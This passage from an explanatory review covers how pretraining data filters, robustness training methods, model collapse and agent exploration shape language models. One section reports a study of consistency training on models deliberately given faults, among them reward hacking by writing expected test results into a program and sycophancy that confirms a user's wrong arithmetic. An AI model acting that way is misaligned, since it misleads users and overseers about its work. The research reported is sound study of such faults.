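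Mohri and colleagues argue that false text is rare enough not to matter much. They searched the crawl for documents related to exam questions in four subjects and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each document supported or contradicted the right answer. Supporting documents outnumbered contradicting ones by at least 12 to 1 in every subject. But the team picked subjects with rare keywords, such as astronomy and medical genetics. The ratio could be much lower for topics such as diets, vaccines or the history of a disputed border.

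### Whose writing the filters remove

Gururangan and colleagues used the same classifier to find out which writers a quality filter favours. They collected 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 US high schools and matched each school to census data about its surroundings. The table shows how the score, which runs from 0 to 100, changes with one feature when the others stay the same.

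| Feature | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Opinion piece about Trump and the election, not food | +35 |
| Opinion piece about sport, not food | +25 |
| Twice as many words | +9 |
| Contains "I", "we" or "you" | −5 |
| School in an entirely rural county, not an entirely urban one | −7 |
| All local adults have a degree, instead of none | +6 |
| Local home values twice as high | +1 |

This classifier gave higher scores to longer articles, whereas the one trained on OpenOrca favoured short texts. They differed because the developers in the two studies had chosen different sets of texts as examples of good quality.

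The social differences look small individually, but they add up. A school in an urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and homes cost $400,000 has a predicted score about 11 points higher (6.9 + 0.4 × 5.9 + 2 × 1.0) than one in a rural county where 20% have degrees and homes cost $100,000. The features explain only 14% of the variation between schools, so many rural newspapers score higher than many urban ones. The schools were not a random sample, since all of them used the same website template.

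A strict filter can turn a small difference in average score into a large difference in the share of documents kept. Suppose document scores in two regions follow bell curves of equal width, and the second region's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. A filter that keeps the top half of the first region's documents keeps 42% of the second's. A filter that keeps the top 10% of the first region's keeps 6.9% of the second's, and one that keeps the top 2% keeps only 1.2%. As the filter gets stricter, the pass rate for the second region's documents therefore falls from 84% of the first region's rate to 60%.

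Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, looked at 10.3 million websites whose creators describe themselves on an "about" page. They ran ten language and quality filters on a page from each site. Even the simplest quality filter, which applies fixed rules about length, repetition, symbols and common words, removed some creators' pages far more often than others'. It removed 19% of pages from sites about law and 47% from sites about women's fashion. Among individuals, it removed 16% of counsellors' pages and 42% of jewellery designers'.

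Much of this is probably due to what the pages contain. When Lucy and colleagues read pages with low English scores from the most heavily filtered topics, they found product names and specifications that would originally have accompanied pictures. A language model can learn little from a list of ring sizes, but a rule that removes such lists also removes some of the web's text about clothes, crafts and art. A developer who looks only at general test scores won't notice this loss.

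Differences between regions were smaller. The same rules removed 26% of pages from northern Europe and 31% from eastern Asia. These figures understate the effect of a full pipeline, because Lucy and colleagues had already excluded pages that a language detector rated as less than 50% likely to be English. They found that language detectors can remove English text from countries where English is not the main language, partly because the detectors assume that each page is in one language. Developers have also used different thresholds with the same detector, some 50% and others 65%, so a page that mixes English and Hindi might pass in one dataset and fail in another.

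Giving a chatty school newspaper a low score suits developers who want prose that reads like an encyclopedia, but not those who want a system that understands everyone who writes to it. These studies measured which pages filters remove but did not train models on the filtered data, so they don't show how much worse a model becomes for the people whose writing is missing. Loosening the filters would not necessarily help those people, because it would also let in more of the web's stereotypes.

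### Removing harmful text

Developers also filter out abusive or dangerous text, and the evidence on whether this helps seems to conflict. Kenneth Li and colleagues argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) that pretraining on toxic text gives a model better internal representations, which makes toxic behaviour easier to remove in post-training. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text about dangerous subjects before pretraining and found that the models stayed ignorant of those subjects.

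A model has to recognise insults to avoid using them, and it learns to recognise them from examples. If it represents abusive text as something distinct, post-training has a clear target to suppress. Dangerous knowledge differs from toxicity, which is a way of writing, because it consists of facts and procedures. If a model has learned how to make a weapon, post-training can teach it to refuse to help, but the model still has the knowledge, and someone who can retrain it may undo the refusal. If the knowledge was never in the training data, that person has to supply it.

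Keeping some toxic text in the training data can make a system easier to correct, which helps a developer who controls the finished system. Removing dangerous knowledge hinders outsiders who want to misuse it. A developer could therefore sensibly do both, keeping some toxic text but removing instructions for making weapons.

Removing knowledge works best for details that a model can't work out from other text, and it does little if the system can look them up on the web. A filter for dangerous biology may also remove ordinary medical text. Filters for abusive language have a similar problem. Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work in which lists of banned words disproportionately removed text by and about minority groups, and a study in which a popular hate-speech detector's ratings reflected the views of annotators who tended to rate African American dialects as more toxic.

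## Training methods that aim at robustness

Developers can also keep the data as it is and change how a model learns from it. Standard training minimises the average loss, so a cue that fails for one patient in twenty raises that loss only slightly. Most of the methods below give such failures more weight or make the misleading cue harder to use. Each depends on an assumption about how the data will change, which developers often can't confirm from the data they have.

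### Worst-group training

Worst-group training divides the training examples into groups and minimises the largest group loss instead of the average:

plain training: minimise *w*₁*L*₁ + *w*₂*L*₂ + …

worst-group training: minimise the largest of *L*₁, *L*₂, …

In practice, the training program gives more weight to groups with larger losses. In the earlier X-ray example, the scanner's mark gives the right answer for 95% of patients, and the shadow on the lung gives it for 80%. The table divides the patients by whether the mark gives the right answer.

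| Model | Errors where the mark is right (95% of patients) | Errors where the mark is wrong (5%) | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the mark | 0% | 100% | 5% | 100% |
| Follows the shadow | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Worst-group training makes the model rely on the shadow instead of the mark, which it relies on under plain training. The method can therefore remove a shortcut that predicts better than the true cue, which more data of the same kind cannot do. It lowers accuracy on the original data by 15 points, so it is worthwhile only if the mark is likely to stop being a reliable cue later. Someone also has to record which training images carry the mark.

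Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested the method on three tasks. One was Waterbirds, with its mismatched birds and backgrounds. The CelebA task was to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures showed blond men. The MultiNLI task was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" were a misleading sign of contradiction. The table shows accuracy on new examples from the group on which the model did worst.

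| Task | Plain, full training | Worst-group, full training | Plain, stopped early | Worst-group, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With full training, the method gained nothing on CelebA and almost nothing on MultiNLI. A large network can fit every training example, including the exceptions, which brings every group's loss close to zero and leaves no worst group to improve. On CelebA, with or without the method, the network was almost perfect on the blond men it had trained on and mostly wrong about new ones. Stopping training early prevents the network from fitting everything, so it matters which group the training favours. A strong penalty on large weights worked about as well for the images but did not help on MultiNLI. The gain on CelebA came with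 a drop in average accuracy from 94.8% to 91.8%.

Small groups remain a problem because a network can fit a few examples without learning anything that applies to new ones. On Waterbirds, with the strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images in the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add an allowance of *C*/√*n* to the loss of a group with *n* examples. The allowance for the smallest group, with 56 images, is about eight times that for the largest, with 3,498.

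### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation needs data from several environments, such as different hospitals, but does not need a record of which images carry a misleading cue. It looks for features of the input for which the same final classifier is optimal in every environment.

Suppose the scanner's mark is right for 95% of patients in one hospital and 70% in another, while the shadow is right for 80% in both. The best weight for a cue is its log-odds of being right. The shadow's best weight is 1.39 in both hospitals, but the mark's is 2.94 in the first and 0.85 in the second, so no single weight for the mark is best in both. If a model must use the same weights in both hospitals, and those weights must be the best for each, it has to ignore the mark.

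The method assumes that the true cue works equally well everywhere and that the misleading one doesn't. The misleading mark therefore passes the test if both hospitals use portable scanners in the same way, and the shadow, which is the true cue, may fail if it is clearer on one hospital's machines.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared eight such methods with plain training. They trained 45,900 networks on seven image datasets, each time holding back one environment for testing. They used the same network designs for every method and made 20 attempts to find good settings for each. When they chose among those attempts by accuracy on the training environments, none of the eight methods beat plain training by more than one percentage point on average.

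Coloured MNIST, one of the seven datasets, shows why choosing a model is part of the problem. The colour of its digits predicts the answer well in two environments but misleads in the third.

| Method | Seven datasets, chosen on training environments | Coloured digits, chosen on training environments | Coloured digits, chosen on the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 67.0% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
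| Invariant risk minimisation | 66.0% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| Worst-group training | 65.5% | 52.0% | 61.2% |

Invariant risk minimisation did produce better models for the coloured digits, but a developer without data from the test environment would not have picked them, because models that follow colour score higher on the training environments. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports separate results for the environment where the colours mislead. Plain training scored 21.1% there, invariant risk minimisation 21.5% and worst-group training 21.2%, all well below the 50% expected from random guessing. The paper's own method scored 59.9%, so the failure was avoidable.

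The poor results of worst-group training are consistent with Sagawa and colleagues' findings because the two studies defined groups differently. Sagawa and colleagues grouped examples by the combination of answer and misleading cue, whereas Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz treated each environment as a group. If colour predicts the answer in both training environments, focusing on the worse one doesn't discourage the model from relying on colour.

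Plain training also did well because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave it careful tuning, data augmentation and a larger network than most earlier studies had used. Data augmentation means randomly cropping, flipping or recolouring the training images so that the network can't depend on the details that change. This works when the changes happen to destroy the misleading cue.

Later work offers two explanations for the special methods' weak results. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) argues that adding a robustness penalty to the loss can make a model worse at the task itself, and therefore on both familiar and new data. It proposes reducing the penalty only as far as possible without raising the average loss above its minimum. *Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022) attributes the differences between methods to how well they balance fitting the data against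 keeping the model simple. It recommends plain training with a simplicity penalty, whose strength developers choose by holding back one training environment at a time. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison, however, choosing models that way lowered the average accuracy of plain training from 67.0% to 63.8%.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer weights the features that earlier layers compute. A network that follows a shortcut may therefore have also learned the true cue but given it too little weight. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson tested this on Waterbirds by replacing the test images' backgrounds with plain grey.

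| Training images with a matching background | Worst group, normal test images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network recognised birds almost equally well in all three cases when the background could not mislead it. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore keep the earlier layers fixed and retrain only the last one, using a small set of images in which every combination of bird and background is equally common. This takes minutes on a single graphics processor, but someone must still know which cue is misleading and collect the balanced set.

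The networks had already trained on ImageNet, so they may have had good features for birds from the start. But Kirichenko and colleagues got similar results without earlier training. They used joined images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a simple digit above a harder picture. When the digit matched the answer in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new last layer could recover the harder cue almost perfectly. It could not when the digit matched every time and the harder picture showed a car or a truck. In those experiments, simplicity bias mostly affected which features the network used, and it affected which ones the network learned well only in that last case.

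Last-layer retraining has had more mixed results on medical data. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that it can improve accuracy in the worst-performing group but that the retrained model remains susceptible to misleading cues.

### When nobody can list the groups

Worst-group training protects only the groups on its list. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove that any division of a population contains at least one group that causes a problem if it is left off the list. Either worst-group training does no better than plain training for the listed groups, or it can leave the omitted group worse off than plain training would. The theorem doesn't imply that every omitted group is worse off.

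Some older methods are presented as working without group labels. Just Train Twice, for example, trains a model, then trains a second one with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. But developers usually chose the settings for such methods using a separate set of validation examples that had group labels. Just Train Twice reaches 81.1% accuracy on the worst group in CelebA when those labels are available. Gourabathina and colleagues measured 48.3% without them, compared with 57.6% for plain training. On GRACE, a registry of heart patients, its worst-group accuracy was 67.2%, compared with 93.3% for plain training.

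Their own method, MARLA, uses the model's errors in place of group labels:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way on 80% of the training data.
2. On the other 20%, note the probability *p* that the model gives to each right answer, and weight the example by e^(γ(1 − *p*)). With γ = 4, an example with *p* = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with *p* = 0.9.
3. Find the few directions in the model's features along which the heavily weighted examples differ most.
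4. Learn a correction to the model's output that uses only those directions.

| Dataset | Worst group, plain | Worst group, MARLA | Average, plain | Average, MARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 90.1% | 84.1% | 93.7% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 82.8% | 95.0% | 95.2% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 41.7% | 75.3% | 88.6% | 79.6% |
| MIMIC-IV (intensive care) | 72.1% | 78.2% | 80.0% | 81.0% |
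| GRACE | 93.3% | 94.2% | 95.1% | 95.8% |

The gain on GRACE is smaller than the variation between runs, and the gain on CheXpert comes with a nine-point drop in average accuracy. Last-layer retraining, which the team also ran without group labels, did almost as well as MARLA on Waterbirds (89.0%) and slightly better on CheXpert (75.8%). On MultiNLI it scored 63.8%, below plain training.

MARLA can't distinguish a neglected group from a set of wrong labels, because the model gives both a low probability. It also needs some examples on which the shortcut fails. If the scanner's mark predicts the correct label for every patient in the data, a model that relies on it makes no errors for MARLA to learn from. Fazla and Hashemi instead avoid group labels by selecting training data. They train a deliberately biased model and use it to measure separately how hard each example's misleading cues and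 true cues are to learn. Standard training on the 10% of Waterbirds they selected this way raised worst-group accuracy by 11.33 points.

For text, a language model can suggest what the groups might be. In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), the model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false. The system keeps patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. Another language model then edits each pattern out of some texts without changing their meaning. If the classifier's prediction shifts, the classifier was relying on the pattern, and the system then uses that pattern to define the groups for last-layer retraining.

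This check matters because a model doesn't necessarily use every pattern in the data. Of ten patterns in a set of sentence pairs, BERT, a small language model, relied on nine and the similar RoBERTa on six. On CivilComments, a test of classifying online comments as toxic or not, retraining with the discovered groups gave 70.1% accuracy in the worst group, the same as retraining with identity groups that people had labelled. But the method can only find cues that someone could describe in a line of code about the text, which excludes the camera traces that Stojnić and colleagues found.

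All these tests used classifiers with a few possible answers. Even for such classifiers, 20 cues that are each present or absent define about a million groups, most of which are empty in any real dataset. Pretraining methods therefore usually don't rely on groups.

### Telling the model where a text comes from

Source conditioning puts a document's web domain before its text during pretraining. If the false pages in the Copenhagen example all come from a few sites, the model can learn to answer Copenhagen after those domains and Paris after the others, instead of mixing the two answers. The false pages then interfere less with what the model learns from the true ones, much as Allen-Zhu and Li's marker reduced how much junk interfered with learning useful biographies.

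In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao and colleagues tested this on real web text. They removed the domains for the last part of training so that the model would also work on prompts without one. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched an ordinarily pretrained model on standard tests, using a third less data. This shows that the model learned more efficiently, but not necessarily that it was less biased or fragile. The method also assumes that reliability differs more between sites than within them.

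### Training first on artificial sequences

Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, prepare a language model for noisy text by first training it briefly on meaningless but structured sequences. They generate these sequences with 1,000 small recurrent networks whose weights are random and untrained. The output looks like noise, but each token depends on earlier ones because the networks carry a memory from one token to the next. The language model then trains on ordinary web text.

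When random tokens replaced 15% of the web text, a billion-parameter model first trained on artificial data needed 49% less of that text to reach the same loss as a model without this first stage. The artificial stage used 65 million tokens, about 4% as many as the main training. Completely random tokens did not help, and neither did sequences that matched the artificial data's statistics only across up to three neighbouring tokens. The benefit therefore seems to come from dependencies between tokens that are further apart.

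The preparation apparently changes what the model learns from noisy text later on. The team measured how much a model draws on earlier corrupted tokens when it processes another corrupted token. At the start of pretraining, prepared models did this more than unprepared ones. They then quickly did it less, while unprepared models did it more and more. These results contradict the obvious explanation that the model learns in advance to ignore noise.

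Some of the preparation's benefit does not depend on noise. In one set of runs with a smaller model, it lowered the loss by 0.052 when half the text was noise and by 0.026 when none was. The larger model's main training covered only about 1.6 billion tokens, whereas Olmo 3 used 5.93 trillion, so even if the preparation saves half of a run that short, it may save very little of a much longer one.

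### Predicting representations instead of pixels

Images and video contain a lot of detail that no model can predict. Suppose that a leaf moving in the wind makes a pixel either black (0) or white (1) in the next frame, with equal probability. A model that minimises squared error does best by predicting 0.5, a grey that never occurs. Its average squared error is 0.25, no matter how large the model is. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that models trained to predict every pixel waste capacity on such detail.

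He proposes that a model predict an abstract representation instead. An encoder turns the hidden part of an image or video into a list of numbers, and a predictor estimates those numbers from the visible part. The encoder can keep the presence of a tree and drop the position of each leaf. But the model could reach zero error by giving every input the same numbers, so the training has to prevent this. Commonly, a second encoder produces the target numbers. It slowly follows the first encoder, and the prediction error doesn't adjust it directly.

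Meta's V-JEPA 2, a 2025 model of this type, learned from more than a million hours of video. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how robot arms should pick up and place objects in laboratories that were not in its training data.

Supporters of scaling up ordinary prediction can reply that a model doesn't have to predict an average. Language models predict a probability for every possible next token, and modern video generators produce one sharp video out of many possible ones. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that the video generator Veo 3 could outline objects and solve simple mazes without being trained for those tasks. Neither this result nor V-JEPA 2's settles which approach is less fragile, because the two models differ in much more than what they predict.

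LeCun's argument also concerns unpredictable detail, which is different from misleading detail. If every image from one ward carries the scanner's mark, the mark is easy to predict, and training encourages the encoder to keep it. A hairline fracture may be impossible to predict from the rest of the image, even though the doctor needs to see it.

### Post-training, reasoning and consistency

Post-training can change a model's behaviour without removing the cause of that behaviour. GPT-3.5, for example, described African Americans favourably but still judged dialect speakers harshly. The evidence on longer reasoning is mostly indirect. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, reasoning helped models recall facts under varied wording, but in tests by Ramineni and colleagues, biased answers were more common when the reasoning went back and forth. Neither study compared short and long reasoning in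 the same model on deliberately damaged prompts.

Consistency training addresses fragility more directly by training a model to respond in the same way to related prompts, or across repeated attempts, usually with the model's own answers as the target. Suppose a model answers one yes-or-no question correctly for 60% of its wordings and another for 40%. If training makes it always give its more common answer to each question, it will always be right about the first and always wrong about the second. The model is then no longer brittle on these questions, but its average accuracy is still 50%.

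Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven such methods on open models they had first trained to have a particular fault. The table combines the results of all seven.

| Fault | Example | Runs in which the fault decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Broad misbehaviour after narrow training | Harmful advice on many subjects after training on risky financial advice | 72% |
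| Reward hacking | Writing the expected test results into a program | 63% |
| Shortcut | Using the word "ambiance" to guess a restaurant's rating | 50% |
| Sycophancy | Confirming a user's wrong arithmetic | 25% |

The methods had no systematic effect on the shortcut, the fault closest to fragility, and usually made sycophancy worse. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens faults that vary from answer to answer and strengthens those that are already stable. Answers from two versions of Llama differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy, which followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement.

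But a control experiment suggests that consistency explains only part of this. When Africa and Mani trained models on one self-generated answer per prompt, without comparing or selecting answers, reward hacking decreased in 70% of runs and sycophancy hardly changed. Training on self-generated answers may therefore be enough to weaken the unstable faults, while selecting or revising answers strengthens sycophancy.

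Two of the seven methods train a model to treat a leading prompt like a neutral one. The version that matches the model's internal activity reduced reward hacking by 55 percentage points on average and increased sycophancy by 19. Earlier research found that these methods reduce sycophancy, but it used models that answered neutral prompts properly, while the models here were often sycophantic even on neutral prompts.

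All the faults were artificial, and most of the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters. Consistency training increased sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1 but left it almost unchanged in the versions that Meta had already trained to follow instructions.

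## Learning from AI-written text and from the system's own actions

The training methods described so far assume that the training distribution stays the same whatever the model does. That assumption fails when AI systems write some of the web pages that later systems learn from. It also fails for an agent, a system that takes actions and learns from the outcomes, because the agent's choices determine what it sees. In both cases, a model's errors can change the training data, which can then reinforce those errors.

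### How much of the web is AI-written

For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) took 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl archives. They ran the text through Open Pangram, a detector that scores each page from 0 (human-written) to 1 (AI-generated), and counted every page that scored at least 0.2. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages reached that score. Among pages dated after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, 35% did.

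The 10% figure better reflects what a crawler collects, since much of the web is older than ChatGPT. The 35% figure is closer to what websites now add, but only 10–15% of pages carry a date in their code, and Pew Research Center cautions that these are not a random subset. The share also varies by type of site, from about 9% for .com addresses to 5% for .org and 1% for .edu and .gov in crawls from 2026.

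The detector flagged about 1% of pages in crawls from before ChatGPT, and most of those were probably false alarms. If it still wrongly flags 1% of human-written pages, the true figure for July 2026 is nearer 9% than 10%, ignoring any AI text it misses. Pew also ran 62,370 pages through Pangram's commercial detector, which agreed with the open one on 96% of them. Chance alone could produce much of that agreement, because two detectors that each flagged a random 5% of pages would agree on about 90%.

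Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, used pages saved by the Internet Archive and also arrived at about 35%, but for websites newly published by mid-2025. This doesn't independently confirm Pew's figure, since they also used a Pangram detector. When they compared four detectors beforehand, Pangram's made no errors on texts of more than 50 words, though they tested only 20 AI-written and 20 human-written samples for each range of lengths. It did fail to detect text from two older OpenAI models, so their estimate of zero AI text before ChatGPT may be slightly too low.

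Dolezal and colleagues also found that the average similarity in meaning between AI-written pages was 33% higher than between other pages, and that pages overall were less varied in months with more AI text. They found no significant rise in false claims or in uniformity of style. The monthly correlations are weak evidence either way, because they cover only 33 months and many other things about the web changed in that time.

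Neither study measured how much AI text remains after filtering. If a quality filter kept AI-written pages twice as often as others, a 10% share of AI-written pages would rise to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%.

### A bell curve that learns from itself

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. It can happen even to a model as simple as a bell curve. Draw 100 numbers from a bell curve, fit a new curve to them by maximum likelihood (the curve that makes those numbers most probable), draw 100 numbers from the new curve, and so on. Maximum likelihood measures the spread around the sample's own average, which is always at least as close to the sample as the true average is. It therefore underestimates the variance, on average by a factor of 1 − 1/*n* for *n* numbers. After *t* rounds,

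expected variance = original variance × (1 − 1/*n*)^*t*

With 100 numbers, the expected variance shrinks by 1% each round and reaches about 37% of the original after 100 rounds. Extreme values become rare much faster. In the original curve, one value in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the average, compared with about one in 1.4 million beyond that same distance in a curve with the same average and 37% of the variance.

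Correcting the underestimate does not prevent the collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that with a fixed sample size the variance still goes to zero, even if each estimate is right on average. This happens because errors multiply from round to round. Suppose each round multiplies the variance by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. The average factor is 1, but one round of each kind leaves 1.5 × 0.5 = 75% of the original variance. In a few runs the variance grows enough to keep the average up, while in nearly all the others it shrinks.

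Facts can disappear in the same way. If one sentence in 1,000 mentions a village, a sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37% chance of omitting it. A model that learned only from a sample without the village would never mention it, so later samples of the model's output could not restore it. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of such rare cases early collapse. In late collapse, the output barely resembles the original data and often has far less variety.

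They tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles and had it write continuations of passages from them. They then trained the next generation on those continuations and repeated the process. Later generations predicted the real articles less well, although they still learned part of the task. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with church architecture, while the fifth generation wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages. When each round also included a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

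Repeated training can also amplify social bias. In the earlier example, 70% of texts paired a job with a man, and a system at temperature 0.5 generated "man" 84% of the time. If the next model learned only from that system's output and ran at the same temperature, it would generate "man" 97% of the time, and the one after that 99.9%. Mixing in human-written text greatly slows this. If 10% of the training text in every round came from the previous system and the rest kept the original 70% share, the share of men in the training data would settle at about 72%. With 35% AI text, it would settle at about 78%.

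### Keeping the real data

In the purest form of this experiment, each model learns only from the output of the one before. Real developers keep their old data, and Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, examined how much that helps. In a linear model, where the answer is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, every round of AI-written data adds a new random error. If the new data replaces the old, these errors pile up, and the squared error after *n* rounds is *n* times that of the first model. If the new data joins the old, round *i* supplies only a fraction 1/*i* of the total, so its squared error counts for 1/*i*²:

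error after *n* rounds = first model's error × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

The sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The table includes an intermediate case in which the dataset grows just as fast but contains only text from the latest model.

| Training data in each round | Error after 10 rounds | Error after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Latest model's output, fixed amount | 10 | 100 |
| Latest model's output, growing amount | About 2.9 | About 5.2 |
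| Original data and all later output | 1.55 | 1.63 |

(First model's error = 1.)

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in language models with 9 to 125 million parameters. Loss rose when they replaced the training data with generated text, and stayed level or fell when they added generated text to the existing data. When they replaced the data, loss rose faster if the text was generated at a low temperature, which favours probable text. This suggests that Shumailov and colleagues' experiment somewhat exaggerated the problem, because they generated text with a method that searches for highly probable continuations.

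The experiments on text used short children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written, so even the "real" data was AI-made and had little variety to lose. In a test on photographs of faces, the error kept rising slowly after the team added to the data instead of replacing it, and minor details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that even when the real data is kept alongside AI-written data, the final model does worse than one trained purely on real data.

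Collecting enough new samples in each round can also prevent collapse. In *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) proves that, for simple models, collapse occurs unless the data grows fast enough or developers retain it. In the bell-curve example, if the sample started at 100 and doubled every round, the expected variance would never fall below about 98% of the original.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, make a stronger claim, that as little as 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Their theory also concerns linear models, but it assumes that the synthetic data follows a slightly wrong rule, and that the rule stays equally wrong however much data there is. This makes it a systematic error. With a very large training set of which a share *p* is synthetic, the remaining squared error is roughly

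*p*² × (error of a model trained only on synthetic data)

With *p* = 1%, that is one ten-thousandth of the error from purely synthetic training, and with *p* = 10% it is one hundredth. So there is a limit even at 1%, but it would matter only if the model's other errors were already tiny.

The two results are compatible. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use "collapse" to mean an error that grows without limit over the rounds, while Dohmatob and colleagues use it to mean an error that stops shrinking as the data grows. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' model, larger samples also make each generation's synthetic data more accurate, so the error can keep shrinking. The order of training may also matter. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) proves that the error stops shrinking when training on a mixture, but that a simple two-stage procedure avoids this.

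Developers have to find AI text before they can limit its share. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring a whole collection instead of single pages. The score combines vocabulary variety, the frequency of rare word sequences, and how much three small language models differ in their estimates of the text's predictability. Legal documents, clinical notes and program code are naturally repetitive, so a detector can mistake them for AI text. Setting the threshold in the obvious way produced four times as many false alarms as intended, but a more careful calibration came close to the target. In a small training test, the AI text did not measurably reduce accuracy, and deleting more text than was AI-written risked doing harm.

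### When AI-written text helps

Developers also deliberately produce AI text for training. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 language models of up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens, to find out when such text helps. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote the synthetic text. It rephrased Common Crawl pages as encyclopedia-style prose or as questions and answers, or it wrote new textbook chapters from keywords.

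| Training data | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rephrased pages only | No faster |
| One-third rephrased pages, two-thirds web text | Same loss 5–10 times faster with large amounts of data |
| Textbook chapters only | Clearly higher loss |
| One-third textbook chapters, two-thirds web text | Lower loss after about 20 billion tokens |

Each rephrased page starts from an existing web page, unlike the numbers in the bell-curve example. The rewriting model can lose or distort some of the original content, but not all the variety has to come from the model. Textbook chapters written from a few keywords depend much more on what the model learned in training, which may be why they did worse.

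Kang and colleagues compared the mixtures with unfiltered web text, so part of the large speed-up may come from cleaning up bad pages, which a filter could also do. Rephrasing doesn't check whether a page is true, and in the poisoning experiments by Graf and colleagues it preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims. Kang and colleagues studied only one round of training, so their results don't show what would happen if each new model rewrote the previous model's pages.

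Checking AI-written text against something outside the model can add information that the model lacked. For example, a developer can run a generated program and keep it only if it works. An agent receives such information constantly because the world responds to its actions, but it learns only about the actions it takes.

### How an agent's choices create its data

Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two routes. It arrives on time on 80% of trips by the first route and 60% by the second. The robot tries each once, then always takes whichever has the better record. With probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%, it is late on the first route and on time on the second. Its record for the first route is then 0%, and its record for the second can never drop to zero, so the robot takes the worse route forever.

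Each trip the robot records is accurate, but more trips would not correct the mistake, because the robot would take them all on the second route. The same can happen to a system that recommends job applicants and learns only from how the people it recommended performed. If the first few from one group happen to do badly, the system may stop recommending that group and never get the results that would correct its mistake. Wu and colleagues argue that language models can develop new social biases through this kind of learning as they explore.

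The usual remedy is exploration, which means sometimes taking an action that doesn't look best. If the robot picked a route at random on one trip in ten, it would take the first route on about 5% of trips and eventually learn that this route is better. After that, it would still take the worse route on about 5% of trips unless it explored less over time. For a robot near a staircase or an agent with access to a company's files, a single bad experiment may do more harm than the information is worth.

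### The noisy television

Random exploration is slow in a large environment, so researchers have also built agents that seek out surprises. Such an agent predicts what it will see next and receives a reward equal to its prediction error. In a maze this works well at first, because new rooms are more surprising than familiar ones. But if one room has a television showing static, the agent can keep collecting rewards by watching it, since static is unpredictable. When researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere added such a television to a simulated maze in 2018, it slowed their agent's learning considerably.

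An agent can make large errors because it has not yet learned something or because the outcome is unpredictable. A single measurement of the error doesn't distinguish these causes, but the change in the error over time often does. As with the pixel of the moving leaf, the best prediction for static is always 0.5, so the squared error stays at 0.25. The other figures in the table are invented.

| What the agent watches | Error at first | Error after practice | Improvement |
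|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| A new room | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| A familiar room | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for improving its predictions will explore a new room and then move on. Another method trains several models on different parts of the agent's experience and rewards the agent for visiting places where the models disagree. After enough experience of static, all the models predict 0.5, so they agree and the agent gets no reward for watching it.

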